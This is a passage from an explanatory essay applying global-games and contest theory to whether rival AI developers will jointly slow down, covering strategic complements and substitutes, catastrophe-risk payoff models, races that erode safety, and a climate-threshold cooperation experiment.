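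Public evidence also has a surprisingly large effect when the threshold is unique. Suppose the error in the published evidence has a standard deviation of 2, and the error in each developer's private evidence has a standard deviation of 1. If the published evidence points to a danger of 4, a developer slows down only if its overall estimate, which combines both sources, is above about 7.3. If the published evidence points to 6, that threshold falls to about 2.7. A developer that is more worried than the published evidence warrants expects its rivals to be less worried than it is, and with complements that is a reason not to slow down. So an alarming public report should make a joint slowdown more likely than the same findings passed privately to each developer would.

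*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* lists an objection to the fourth premise: in most economic settings where coordination matters, people's interactions generate public information that they can use to coordinate. Market prices are the standard example. Among AI developers, model releases and published safety tests might play the same role.

Even with all four premises, the prediction can depend on details that outsiders would struggle to observe. Frankel and colleagues found that the surviving outcome may depend on the exact distribution of the errors. Morris and Shin mention a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is relative to the small ones. An industry with one dominant laboratory might have the same problem.

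### The same example with substitutes

If the gain from slowing is instead θ − cℓ, again with c = 10, it falls as more rivals slow, so slowing is a strategic substitute. The other premises still hold. In particular, racing is still dominant when θ is below 0, and slowing when θ is above 10.

The elimination stops after one round. A developer with an estimate slightly above 0 knows that rivals with estimates below 0 will race. In the first version that was a reason to race as well, but here it is a reason to slow. But rivals with estimates slightly above 0 might also slow, which would be a reason to race, so neither action can be ruled out for this developer.

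The threshold of 5 also fails, but only for estimates on either side of 5. A developer whose estimate is exactly 5 is still indifferent, because it expects half its rivals to slow and 5 − 10 × ½ = 0. The table shows a developer's expected gain from slowing when all its rivals slow if their estimates are above 5 and race if they are below, with the same errors as before.

| Developer's estimate | Share of rivals it expects to slow | Gain from slowing, complements | Gain from slowing, substitutes |
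| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8% | −6.2 | +2.2 |
| 4 | 24% | −3.6 | +1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 76% | +3.6 | −1.6 |
| 7 | 92% | +6.2 | −2.2 |

With complements, each developer wants to follow the rule the others follow. With substitutes, a developer just above the threshold expects most of its rivals to slow and prefers to race, while one just below it expects most of them to race and prefers to slow, so both want to break the rule. Reversing the rule, so that developers slow below 5 and race above it, also fails, because they would then slow at estimates below 0, where racing is dominant.

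If many developers knew the danger exactly, the share that slowed would settle at θ/10, which is 30 per cent at a danger of 3 and 70 per cent at a danger of 7. At those shares, no developer gains by changing its action. With two developers, either one slows while the other races, or each slows with probability θ/10. The industry then slows gradually as danger rises, instead of switching at a single level.

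With substitutes, large errors can bring the threshold back. *Notes on Strategic Substitutes and Complements in Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2005) derives exact conditions for a very similar game with either complements or substitutes. Its formulas imply that the threshold of 5 is an equilibrium of the substitutes version only if the errors have a standard deviation of at least about 2.8, and that elimination leads to it only if the standard deviation is at least about 5.6. Even at 2.8, a developer with an estimate of 5 could not confidently rule out any level of danger between 0 and 10, and could barely guess its rivals' estimates. With complements and no public information, the threshold is unique whatever the size of the errors.

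Removing public information makes it easier to reach a single answer by elimination when actions are complements, and harder when they are substitutes. Morris and Shin credit this point to the economist Roger Guesnerie.

### Why relabelling the actions does not help

With two developers, the substitutes version is a game of chicken at every danger level between 0 and 10. Reversing the order of one player's actions turns chicken into a game of complements, so the theorem of Frankel and colleagues may seem to apply after all.

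If "up" means slowing for developer A and racing for developer B, each developer gains more from moving up when the other does, so the first premise now holds. But the theorem also requires a higher θ to make both developers more inclined to move up. More danger inclines both towards slowing, which is up for A but down for B, so this second premise no longer holds.

The elimination argument shows why no choice of labels could work. It spreads outwards from levels of danger at which some pair of actions is dominant. Those pairs are "both race" at the bottom and "both slow" at the top, but in each stable outcome in between, one developer slows and the other races. Carlsson and van Damme's theorem doesn't mention complements, but one of its conditions has the same effect. The theorem selects a pair of actions only if there is a continuous path of possible payoffs along which the pair is always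 risk dominant, and both actions are strictly dominant at some point on it. If only danger varies, "A slows, B races" has no such path, because slowing is never dominant for A at the same level of danger as racing is dominant for B.

Risk dominance couldn't choose between the two outcomes anyway. The test for two-player games in the MIT slides multiplies what each player would lose by deviating alone from an outcome, then compares the products. When A slows and B races, A would lose θ by switching and B would lose 10 − θ. When A races and B slows, the losses are swapped, so the product is θ(10 − θ) for both outcomes.

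Relabelling would help if the developers were uncertain about something that pushed them in opposite directions, as which of them is ahead might. It doesn't help when they are uncertain about a danger that threatens both, because that pushes them in the same direction.

### When complementarity fails only in places

Economists have also looked for unique predictions in games where actions are complements over only part of the range. The best-known case is Goldstein and Pauzner's model of bank runs (circulated in 2000, published in 2005), in which depositors decide whether to withdraw early or wait. While the bank can still pay everyone who withdraws early, each extra depositor who waits makes waiting more attractive to the rest. But once the bank has run out of money, further withdrawals only reduce each early withdrawer's share, which weakens the incentive to withdraw.

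Complementarity therefore fails on one side, but the gain from waiting still changes sign only once as more depositors wait, a weaker condition called single crossing. Goldstein and Pauzner also assume a very large number of depositors, dominance regions at both ends and uniformly distributed errors. They prove that the game then has only one equilibrium, which is a threshold equilibrium. Morris and Shin show that there is still exactly one threshold equilibrium for a wider class of error distributions, in which a higher estimate always shifts the odds towards higher states. They did not know whether other kinds of equilibrium could also exist in that case.

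This result is of limited help with slowing AI because single crossing has to hold at every level of danger. A rise in danger that adds the same amount to every gain can break it, as the government payment did in the earlier example. If danger is added to the gain from slowing and can take any value, single crossing holds at every level only if the gain never falls as more rivals slow, which is the strong form again. Goldstein and Pauzner's model avoids this problem because the state of the economy doesn't affect what depositors get from a bank that has already failed.

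Complementarity can also fail at levels of danger away from the threshold without changing the prediction, as long as the errors of slowing and racing there still favor the predicted action for a developer with suitably optimistic or pessimistic beliefs. There is little room for such failures at the threshold itself. Morris and Shin show that if the gain from slowing falls over any range of ℓ at θ*, the threshold rule is no longer an equilibrium for some distribution of errors.

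*A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements* (Karp, Lee and Mason 2003; journal version 2007) models a game in which actions can be complements or substitutes, depending on how many players act. It assumes a continuum of players, uniform errors, and a gain from acting of θ + f(α), where α is the share of players who act and f is a smooth function. Actions are complements where f rises and substitutes where it falls. For AI, f might rise while few developers are slowing and fall once most are, because the last developer still racing would have the market almost to itself. If f falls steeply enough, strategies no longer follow a threshold, because a more alarming estimate can make a developer less likely to slow by implying that more of its rivals will.

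Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2014), in a comment on *A Global Game with Strategic Substitutes and Complements*, found a gap even in the proof that this model always has an equilibrium. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem that requires the set of strategies to be compact, but the set isn't compact under the measure of distance the proof uses. They offered a different proof in a companion note, for a version with finitely many players.

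### Developers who differ

When developers have different payoffs, the game can have a unique equilibrium even if slowing is a strategic substitute. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2021), in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, prove this for any finite number of players who each choose between two actions. As the errors vanish, one equilibrium remains, in which the players switch at different levels of the state, in an order determined by the differences in their payoffs. Harrison's earlier working paper on the same problem requires the players' dominance regions to overlap in sequence.

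In *Monotone Global Games* (2018; journal version 2019), Hoffmann and Sabarwal cover games with strategic complements, strategic substitutes and mixtures of the two. They assume finitely many players and actions, payoffs that vary continuously with the state, and independent errors with a bounded, symmetric distribution. In any given state, each player must have either complements or substitutes, but which one can change with the state. The gain from an action need not rise with the state, and a dominance region is needed at only one end of the range of states.

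In return, they need each player to be willing to play its part in the predicted outcome even when fairly unsure that the others will play theirs. For each player, let p be the lowest probability of the others playing their parts at which it is worthwhile to do the same. With two players, the two values of p must sum to less than 1. With n > 2 players, each p must be below 1/n. If this holds over a range of states that reaches into the outcome's dominance region, it is the only outcome left throughout the range once the errors are small enough.

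In the complements example with two developers, p for slowing is 1 − θ/10, so the condition holds for a joint slowdown when θ is above 5 and for a joint race when θ is below 5, the same threshold as before. With four developers, the theorem guarantees a joint slowdown only above 7.5 and a joint race only below 2.5, while methods that assume complementarity still give a threshold of 5. The theorem is more general, but it does not settle the outcome between 2.5 and 7.5. Hoffmann and Sabarwal show that this range is narrower if players think of their opponents as a few groups whose members all see the same signal.

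The theorem also applies to the substitutes example if the developers differ slightly. Suppose that developer A gains θ − 10ℓ from slowing and B gains θ − 2 − 10ℓ. For the outcome "A slows, B races", the two values of p are 1 − θ/10 and (θ − 2)/10, which sum to 0.8. The condition holds, so for small enough errors the prediction is that A slows from a danger of about 0 while B races until about 12. If the developers are identical, the sum is exactly 1 and the condition fails. A modest, commonly known difference in willingness to slow is therefore enough to determine which developer slows while the other races, but the two developers have different switching points, and these are far apart.

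Hoffmann and Sabarwal give the example of a confrontation between two countries in which only one country's appetite for aggression is uncertain. The other country backs down if it sees that this appetite is even slightly greater than its own.

### Privately known costs

The payoffs in that example come from Baliga and Sjöström's work on conflict games, in which each side privately knows its own preference for aggression. These games can have a unique equilibrium whether they resemble a stag hunt or chicken. Each side is uncertain about its rival's preferences, even if both agree about the danger.

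Suppose two developers both know θ, and each gains θ − k + Xq from slowing, where k is its private cost, q is the probability that its rival slows and X is the cross effect. Each slows if its cost is below some cutoff. If one developer raises its cutoff slightly, the probability that it slows rises by the increase times the density of costs at the cutoff. The other developer's best cutoff moves by X times this change in probability. If the size of X times the density is always below 1, each reaction is smaller than the change that caused it, and only one pair of cutoffs can be an equilibrium, whether X is positive or negative. When costs are independent and spread evenly over a range, this condition requires the range to be wider than the size of X.

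The sign of X still affects how strongly the developers respond to danger. If costs are spread evenly over a range of 6 and X = +3, each extra unit of danger raises a developer's probability of slowing by one-third, because each developer's greater willingness to slow encourages the other. If X = −3, the increase is only one-ninth. In both cases, the developers can switch at different danger levels, since each one's switching point depends on its own private cost.

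## How catastrophe risk changes the answer

The risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone can make slowing either a strategic complement or a strategic substitute, depending mostly on how much the danger grows when a second developer joins the race.

In August 2026, a philosophy teacher posted the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* on the forum LessWrong. It contains one of the simplest models of such a catastrophe and concludes, as Katzke and Futerman did, that the race can be a stag hunt. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor.

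### When only the winner's system matters

In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes, so R = 0. If only one does, it wins, and if both do, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner loses control of its system with probability p, and both sides then suffer a loss of D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses L. The loser's own system never matters, because the essay assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. The other payoffs are therefore:

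T = (1 − p)W − pD

S = −(1 − p)L − pD

P = (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD

Racing alone is better than a joint slowdown when T is above 0, which is true as long as p is below

p* = W/(W + D).

p* is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. With W = L, as the essay assumes, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below p* and a stag hunt above it.

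The cross effect is R + P − S − T. Since R is 0 and S + T = (1 − p)(W − L) − 2pD = 2P, the cross effect equals −P. Slowing is therefore a complement exactly when P is negative, meaning that a joint race is worse than a joint slowdown. These two conditions don't generally coincide, but they do here because a side's payoff in an even race is the average of its payoffs from racing alone and slowing alone.

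With W = L = 1 and D = 9, the payoffs at two levels of risk are:

| Risk p | R | S | T | P | Cross effect | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | −1.40 | +0.50 | −0.45 | +0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −2.60 | −1.00 | −1.80 | +1.80 | Stag hunt |

Slowing is a complement in both rows. If the rival is racing, slowing gives up the chance of winning without reducing the danger. If the rival has slowed, slowing removes the danger completely.

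The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual deterrence cannot work for AI unless the risk of doom is "well north of 50%", because a side that holds back is helpless if its rival secretly builds a system that works. The author answers that p* doesn't depend on L, so the fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but L does affect how much each side must trust the other in a stag hunt. At a risk of 20 per cent, a side with L = 1 should slow if it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad (L = 3), it has to be more than 62 per cent sure.

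The ratio of D to W is also open to dispute. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader suggested that winning could be as good as doom would be bad, because the winner might shape the whole future according to its own values. An individual leader might also see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. If W equals D, p* rises to 50 per cent.

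Two of the essay's other assumptions, about the size of L and the odds of winning, matter more for the cross effect than for p*. If a side gains more by winning than it loses by being beaten, P can be positive when the risk of catastrophe is low. With L = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, P is positive when p is below about 2.7 per cent, where the game is deadlock and slowing is a substitute. If L is 1 again and p is 5 per cent, but one side would win a joint race four times out of five, the cross effect is +1.02 for the favourite and −0.12 for the underdog. The underdog gives up little by slowing, since it would probably lose the race anyway.

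For global games, the model has a more serious weakness. The gain from slowing against a racing rival is

S − P = −(1 − p)(W + L)/2,

which is negative unless p is exactly 1. Even at a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, a side that expects its rival to race does better by racing. So there is no range of danger in which slowing is dominant, and both sides racing remains an equilibrium at every risk short of certainty. The rule of treating the rival's two actions as equally likely would put the switching point at 18 per cent with W = L = 1 and D = 9, but the elimination argument that justifies this rule has nowhere to start at the dangerous end.

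The essay notes that a developer loses nothing by slowing when p = 1, but dismisses that case as unrealistic. Dismissing it is reasonable when asking whether an agreement could hold, but not when asking whether developers will all switch at some particular level of danger. In the comments, the author adds that slowing can be the best choice over a wide range of risks if a losing developer's system could also cause the catastrophe.

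### When two racers are more dangerous than one

Let p1 be the probability of catastrophe when one side races and p2 the probability when both do. If W = L, the payoffs change to T = (1 − p1)W − p1·D, S = −(1 − p1)W − p1·D and P = −p2·D, and the cross effect is

(2·p1 − p2)·D.

Slowing is a strategic complement only if the risk of catastrophe with two racers (p2) is less than twice the risk with one (p1). Slowing lowers the risk from p2 to p1 if the rival is racing, and from p1 to zero if the rival has slowed. The cross effect is positive when the second reduction is larger.

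The table again uses W = L = 1 and D = 9.

| p1 | p2 | R − T | S − P | Cross effect | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | −0.50 | −0.95 | +0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 10% | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | −0.50 | +0.40 | −0.90 | Chicken |
| 20% | 20% | +1.00 | −0.80 | +1.80 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 36% | +1.00 | +0.64 | +0.36 | Harmony |

In the chicken case, the payoff from racing alone is 0.5. If a second player also races, the risk quadruples and the payoff falls to −1.8, which is worse than the −1.4 from slowing and losing the race.

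The 36 per cent in the last row is the combined risk from two systems that each have an independent 20 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. If each system's risk is p1, the combined risk is p2 = 2·p1 − p1², so the cross effect is p1²·D. Slowing is always a complement in this case, but only weakly when the risk is small. With the same W, L and D, racing is dominant when each system's risk is below 10 per cent, and slowing is dominant when it is above 11.1 per cent. The game is a stag hunt only in the narrow band between those values. Because this version has dominance regions at both ends, the argument from global games applies and gives a switching point of about 10.5 per cent.

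That weak complementarity disappears if competition makes developers even slightly less careful. Suppose a lone racer's system has a 5 per cent risk, but each system's risk rises to 5.2 per cent when both race. The combined risk is then just over 10 per cent, more than double the lone racer's, so slowing is a strategic substitute. If only the winner's system matters, competition has to more than double that system's risk to make slowing a substitute.

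### How competition makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models how much caution developers give up in order to win. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams and runs from 0 to 1.

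If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. Here μ is the importance of capability, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. In the two-team case, halving the enmity removes the risk. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because capability then matters more relative to cutting corners.

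A team with no rival has nothing to gain from cutting corners, so it would take every precaution. If enough caution can remove all danger, p1 is then 0. With W = L, the cross effect is −p2·D, and dropping out of the race is a substitute at any level of danger that competition creates, because one developer's exit makes the technology safe for the other to build. If a lone developer would still face a substantial risk, p1 is positive and the cross effect could have either sign.

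Staying in the race but taking more care is a different decision from leaving it, and in the same model the teams' safety levels are strategic complements. If a rival raises its safety level, it becomes less likely to win, so a team's own safety level is more likely to determine the outcome. If the rival does win, it is also more likely to succeed, which makes losing less bad. For two teams with equal safety levels and a smooth, symmetric distribution of the gap in their capabilities, the cross-partial is (2 − e)g, where g is the density of that distribution at zero. This is always positive. Whether Armstrong and colleagues' model supports complementarity therefore depends on whether "slowing" means leaving the race or running it more carefully.

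The paper's best-known result is that giving teams more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed two of the model's assumptions. In their version, the better performer is more likely, but not certain, to win. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance if m = 1 and a 99 per cent chance if m = 50. In the original model, m is in effect infinite, so the better performer always wins.

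Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners gives a racer less of an advantage. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, the two are equally dangerous at about m = 6. Below that, it is safer for rivals to know where they stand, since those that are far apart compete less. They cite the space race after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik as a case where rivals took more risks once they knew they were close. So a second racer may add much less danger than the original model implies, at least while nobody knows which line of research will succeed.

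Their other change is to let the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, for example because both sides run risky tests. This makes each side less careful, because it gets the full benefit of its own precautions only if it wins. When neither side knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both sides' precautions count equally, each side chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted. This halving does not apply if a side would have taken full precautions when only the winner's counted.

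Rivals of unequal ability don't necessarily both cut corners on safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Several developers and three kinds of safety

With more than two developers, the level of danger depends on how their separate decisions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways in which individual contributions can produce a public good, a benefit that everybody shares. Under the summation rule, the amount of the good depends on the total of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends on the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it depends only on the largest.

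For AI, the public good is safety. In an example with four developers and a catastrophe loss of 9, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if all four race. The table shows how much one developer reduces its own expected loss by slowing, depending on how many of its three rivals slow.

| How safety works | No rival slows | One slows | Two slow | All three slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest link: the risk stays at 20% if anyone races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |
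| Summation: each racer adds 5 points of risk | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Best shot: one developer's pause makes AI safe for all | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weakest-link rule, slowing reduces the danger only if everyone else slows too, so with respect to the danger it is a strategic complement. The essay's model is the two-player case of this rule. Four independent systems, each with a 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, fall between the weakest-link and summation rules. The reduction in danger from slowing one of them rises slightly, from 0.39 when no rival slows to 0.45 when all three do, because a rival that keeps racing may cause the catastrophe anyway.

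The best-shot rule applies if a developer that pauses spends the time on safety research that everyone can use. Once one developer has done the work, another pause adds nothing, so pauses are strategic substitutes. A pause probably wouldn't remove all the danger, though. If one developer's research cuts its rival's risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the result is the chicken case from earlier, with p1 = 0.05 and p2 = 0.2. This requires the paused developer to publish its methods, its rivals to adopt them, and the methods to work on systems more advanced than those they were tested on. If a pause produces no usable research, its only effect is that one fewer developer is racing.

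Hirshleifer found that people contribute closer to the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and fall further short of it under the best-shot rule. He used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, nobody can leave the job to others. A developer that thinks any single racer could end the world is in a similar position, provided it expects the rest to slow. That expectation is harder to justify as the number of developers grows. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of slowing, three rivals will all slow 73 per cent of the time, but nine will all slow only 39 per cent of the time.

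The danger is also only part of a developer's payoff. In an extension of the essay's model to four equally matched developers, with W = L = 1, D = 9 and p = 0.2, a developer's total gain from slowing is −0.40 when no rival slows, −0.53 when one does, −0.80 when two do and +1.00 when all three do. The gain falls at first because a race against fewer rivals is easier to win, and it becomes positive only when the last rival slows. Strong complementarity therefore fails even though the danger follows the weakest-link rule. Single crossing still holds because the gain changes sign only once.

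### Risk that falls only on the careless developer

In all these models, a disaster harms every side, including any that slowed. But some harms from haste, such as lawsuits, theft of a poorly guarded AI model, or lost customers after a failure, fall mainly on the developer that rushed.

Suppose racing poses no shared danger but carries an expected private harm of C. With W = L = 1, the gain from slowing is C − 1 whether the rival slows or races, so private risk has no cross effect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if C is below 1 and a harmony game if C is above 1.

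Shared risk in the essay's model makes slowing a complement but never gives a developer a reason to slow alone, whereas private risk does. Adding a private cost of 0.3, again with D = 9, leaves the cross effect at 9p but makes slowing dominant when p is above 70 per cent. The elimination argument can now start from both ends, and the resulting switching point is about 13 per cent. A modest private cost can thus make the prediction unique even if no developer believes that the risk of catastrophe is anywhere near 70 per cent.

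### Not knowing where the danger begins

In the analysis so far, a developer that is unsure about p can use its average estimate. But the danger might begin at a capability level that nobody knows in advance. Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy, where countries don't know how much warming would trigger an abrupt and catastrophic change.

*Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) concluded that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be doesn't affect countries' ability to cooperate, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it typically makes coordination collapse. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much threshold uncertainty it takes to cause that collapse.

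In the experiment, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first proposed a target for the group and made non-binding pledges, which everyone could see. They played five practice rounds in changing groups and then one round that counted.

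In one version, the students knew the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the other four, it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 150, and a computer picked it after the students had contributed. In every version, each group as a whole would have done best by contributing enough to reach the highest possible threshold.

A student's incentive to contribute depended on the width of the range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is w chips wide, each chip inside it lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, so the chip is worth €15/w. Contributing therefore pays only if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The game then has one equilibrium in which everybody contributes enough and another in which nobody contributes, while with a wider range it is a prisoner's dilemma.

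| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who honoured their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15 if it decides the outcome | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 for certain; 6 had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
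| 100–200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 was enough to end successful cooperation, although the average threshold stayed the same. Students facing the wider ranges pledged about as much as those facing the narrower ones, but they didn't contribute what they had pledged.

A known threshold makes contributions complements up to the point at which the group reaches it, because a student's chips are worth contributing only if the others supply the rest. Most of this effect disappears when the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range, because each chip inside the range then reduces risk by the same small amount however many the others contribute, as under the summation rule. If developers knew exactly which capability level was dangerous, each would have a strong reason to stop just short of it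 once the others had. If they know only that it lies somewhere within several generations of models, one developer's delay of a few months slightly reduces the risk for everyone, while that developer bears most of the burden.

This uncertainty differs from the uncertainty in a global game, where private signals can help players settle on one of two equilibria. The students in a group all had the same information about the threshold, and the wider range changed their payoffs so that only the bad equilibrium remained. Developers could face both kinds of uncertainty at once if each has its own estimate of a threshold that none of them knows exactly.

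The experiment probably understates the difficulty for AI developers in one respect. A student who held back chips saved only their price, while a developer that keeps racing may also win its rivals' customers. On the other hand, the students chose only once and couldn't respond to what others did. Barrett and Dannenberg also report that earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds found significant effects only when the uncertainty increased a great deal.

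How contributions combine also seems to matter. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, compared weakest-link and summation versions of a threshold game and found that uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for one member's low contribution. Their working paper, *All It Takes Is One* (2021), reports no effect of uncertainty on contributions under summation, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in the Magdeburg groups. It also reports that non-binding pledges helped, especially under the weakest-link rule.

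A threshold may increase cooperation even if it is uncertain. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that face only gradual damage.

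## How competition for market share changes the answer

A catastrophe would harm every developer, but when one developer loses a customer, another usually gains it. Competing for customers therefore tempts developers to race. Between two equal rivals, though, this competition doesn't by itself make their decisions to slow down strategic complements or substitutes.

Suppose two equal developers divide a market worth 1. Each gets half if both race or both slow, so R = P = 0.5. A developer that races alone gets 0.7 and leaves 0.3 for its rival, so T = 0.7 and S = 0.3. The gain from slowing is −0.2 whether the rival slows (0.5 − 0.7) or races (0.3 − 0.5), so the cross effect is zero. A more valuable market or a more decisive head start makes both losses larger, but they remain equal because a developer gains by racing alone exactly what its rival loses by slowing alone.

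### Leaders and laggards

A contest function is a formula that turns rivals' speeds or capabilities into shares of a prize. In the ratio form, shares are proportional to effort, so a developer that stops gets nothing if its rival makes any effort. In the difference form, shares depend on the gap between the rivals, so a paused developer with a good existing model keeps some of its customers. The difference form seems to better describe the effect of a pause of a few months.

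The logistic function is a common difference form, in which a developer that is g units ahead gets a share of 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Suppose the leader is one unit ahead at equal speeds, and racing alone moves the gap one unit in the racer's favour. The leader then holds 73 per cent of the market at equal speeds, 88 per cent if it races alone and 50 per cent if it slows alone.

| | Both slow (R) | Slows alone (S) | Races alone (T) | Both race (P) | R − T | S − P | Cross effect |
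| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 | −0.15 | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| Laggard | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.08 |

Slowing is a strategic complement for the leader and a strategic substitute for the laggard. The logistic curve is steepest where the rivals are level, so most customers change hands in a close race. If the laggard races, a leader that slows lets it draw level and loses many customers. If the laggard slows, racing would only extend the leader's existing lead, which wins few customers. The laggard gains most from racing when the leader slows, because it can then catch up. In a market of fixed size, the two payoffs always sum to the same total, so the effects of each firm's slowing on the other's incentive to slow are equal and opposite.

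An effect of 0.08 is small. A shared risk of about 0.9 per cent is enough to cancel the laggard's −0.08 if each developer's loss from a catastrophe would be nine times the value of the market and the risk is the same whether one developer races or both do. The effect grows when the contest is more decisive. If the leader is two units ahead and a developer that races alone moves the gap four units in its own favour, the leader's share is 88 per cent at equal speeds, 99.8 per cent if it races alone and 12 per cent if it slows alone. The cross effects are then +0.64 for the leader and −0.64 for the laggard.

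The example also assumes that the leader keeps its lead in a joint slowdown. Followers may find it easier to copy a leader that has slowed down. If the leader's share under a joint slowdown fell from 73 to 65 per cent, a slowdown by the followers would no longer strengthen the leader's incentive to slow.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found this asymmetry among rivals who spend effort to win a prize. A favourite who can commit first chooses more effort than it would without commitment, and an underdog who can commit first chooses less. As Kirkegaard (2024) restates in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, this is because the favourite sees the two efforts as strategic complements and the underdog sees them as strategic substitutes.

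A numerical case shows the pattern. Let two rivals divide a prize worth 100 in proportion to their efforts, with each unit of effort costing 1. The best response to a rival's effort b is 10√b − b:

| Rival's effort | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best response | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 |

A lab's best level of effort rises with its rival's effort while the rival is behind, and falls with it once the rival is ahead. The effect of a slowdown therefore depends on who slows first. If a laggard credibly cuts its effort from 16 to 9, the leader's best effort drops from 24 to 21. If a leader cuts its effort from 49 to 36, the laggard's best effort rises from 21 to 24. On market grounds alone, a slowdown spreads only if the laggard starts it, or if the leader slows so much that it loses the lead.

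*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports an experimental contest that partly confirmed these predictions. Favourites who moved first committed too much effort, and underdogs often chose the best response to it. Kirkegaard shows that Dixit's pattern holds for a wide family of contests in which luck affects both rivals in the same way. It can fail when the rivals' technologies differ, for instance because one pursues ideas with more variable results. In that case, efforts may not be complements for the favourite. Two laboratories that bet on different lines of research might be in that position.

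With more than two developers, even equal ones, competition for market share is no longer neutral. Suppose four developers divide a market in proportion to weights of 1 for a developer that slows and 2.7 for one that races, the same advantage as in the first leader example. One developer's gain from slowing is −0.14 if no rival slows, −0.16 if one does, −0.19 if two do and −0.23 if all three do. Slowing is therefore a strategic substitute for all four, because a developer gains the most from racing when all its rivals slow. Dixit's matching result for many players is that, if there is no odds-on favourite, any player that can commit first will commit to too much effort.

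### When the market is not a fixed prize

A slowdown can also change how much there is to divide. Let M0, M1 and M2 be the value of the whole market when neither, one or both of two equal developers race. Then R = M0/2, P = M2/2 and S + T = M1, so the cross effect is

(M0 + M2)/2 − M1.

How the lone racer and its slower rival split M1 makes no difference.

| What happens to the market | Neither races | One races | Both race | Cross effect |
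| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers wait, and no sales are lost | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| One racer is enough to make it grow | 80 | 100 | 100 | −10 |
| Each racer adds the same amount | 80 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| It grows only if both race | 80 | 80 | 100 | +10 |

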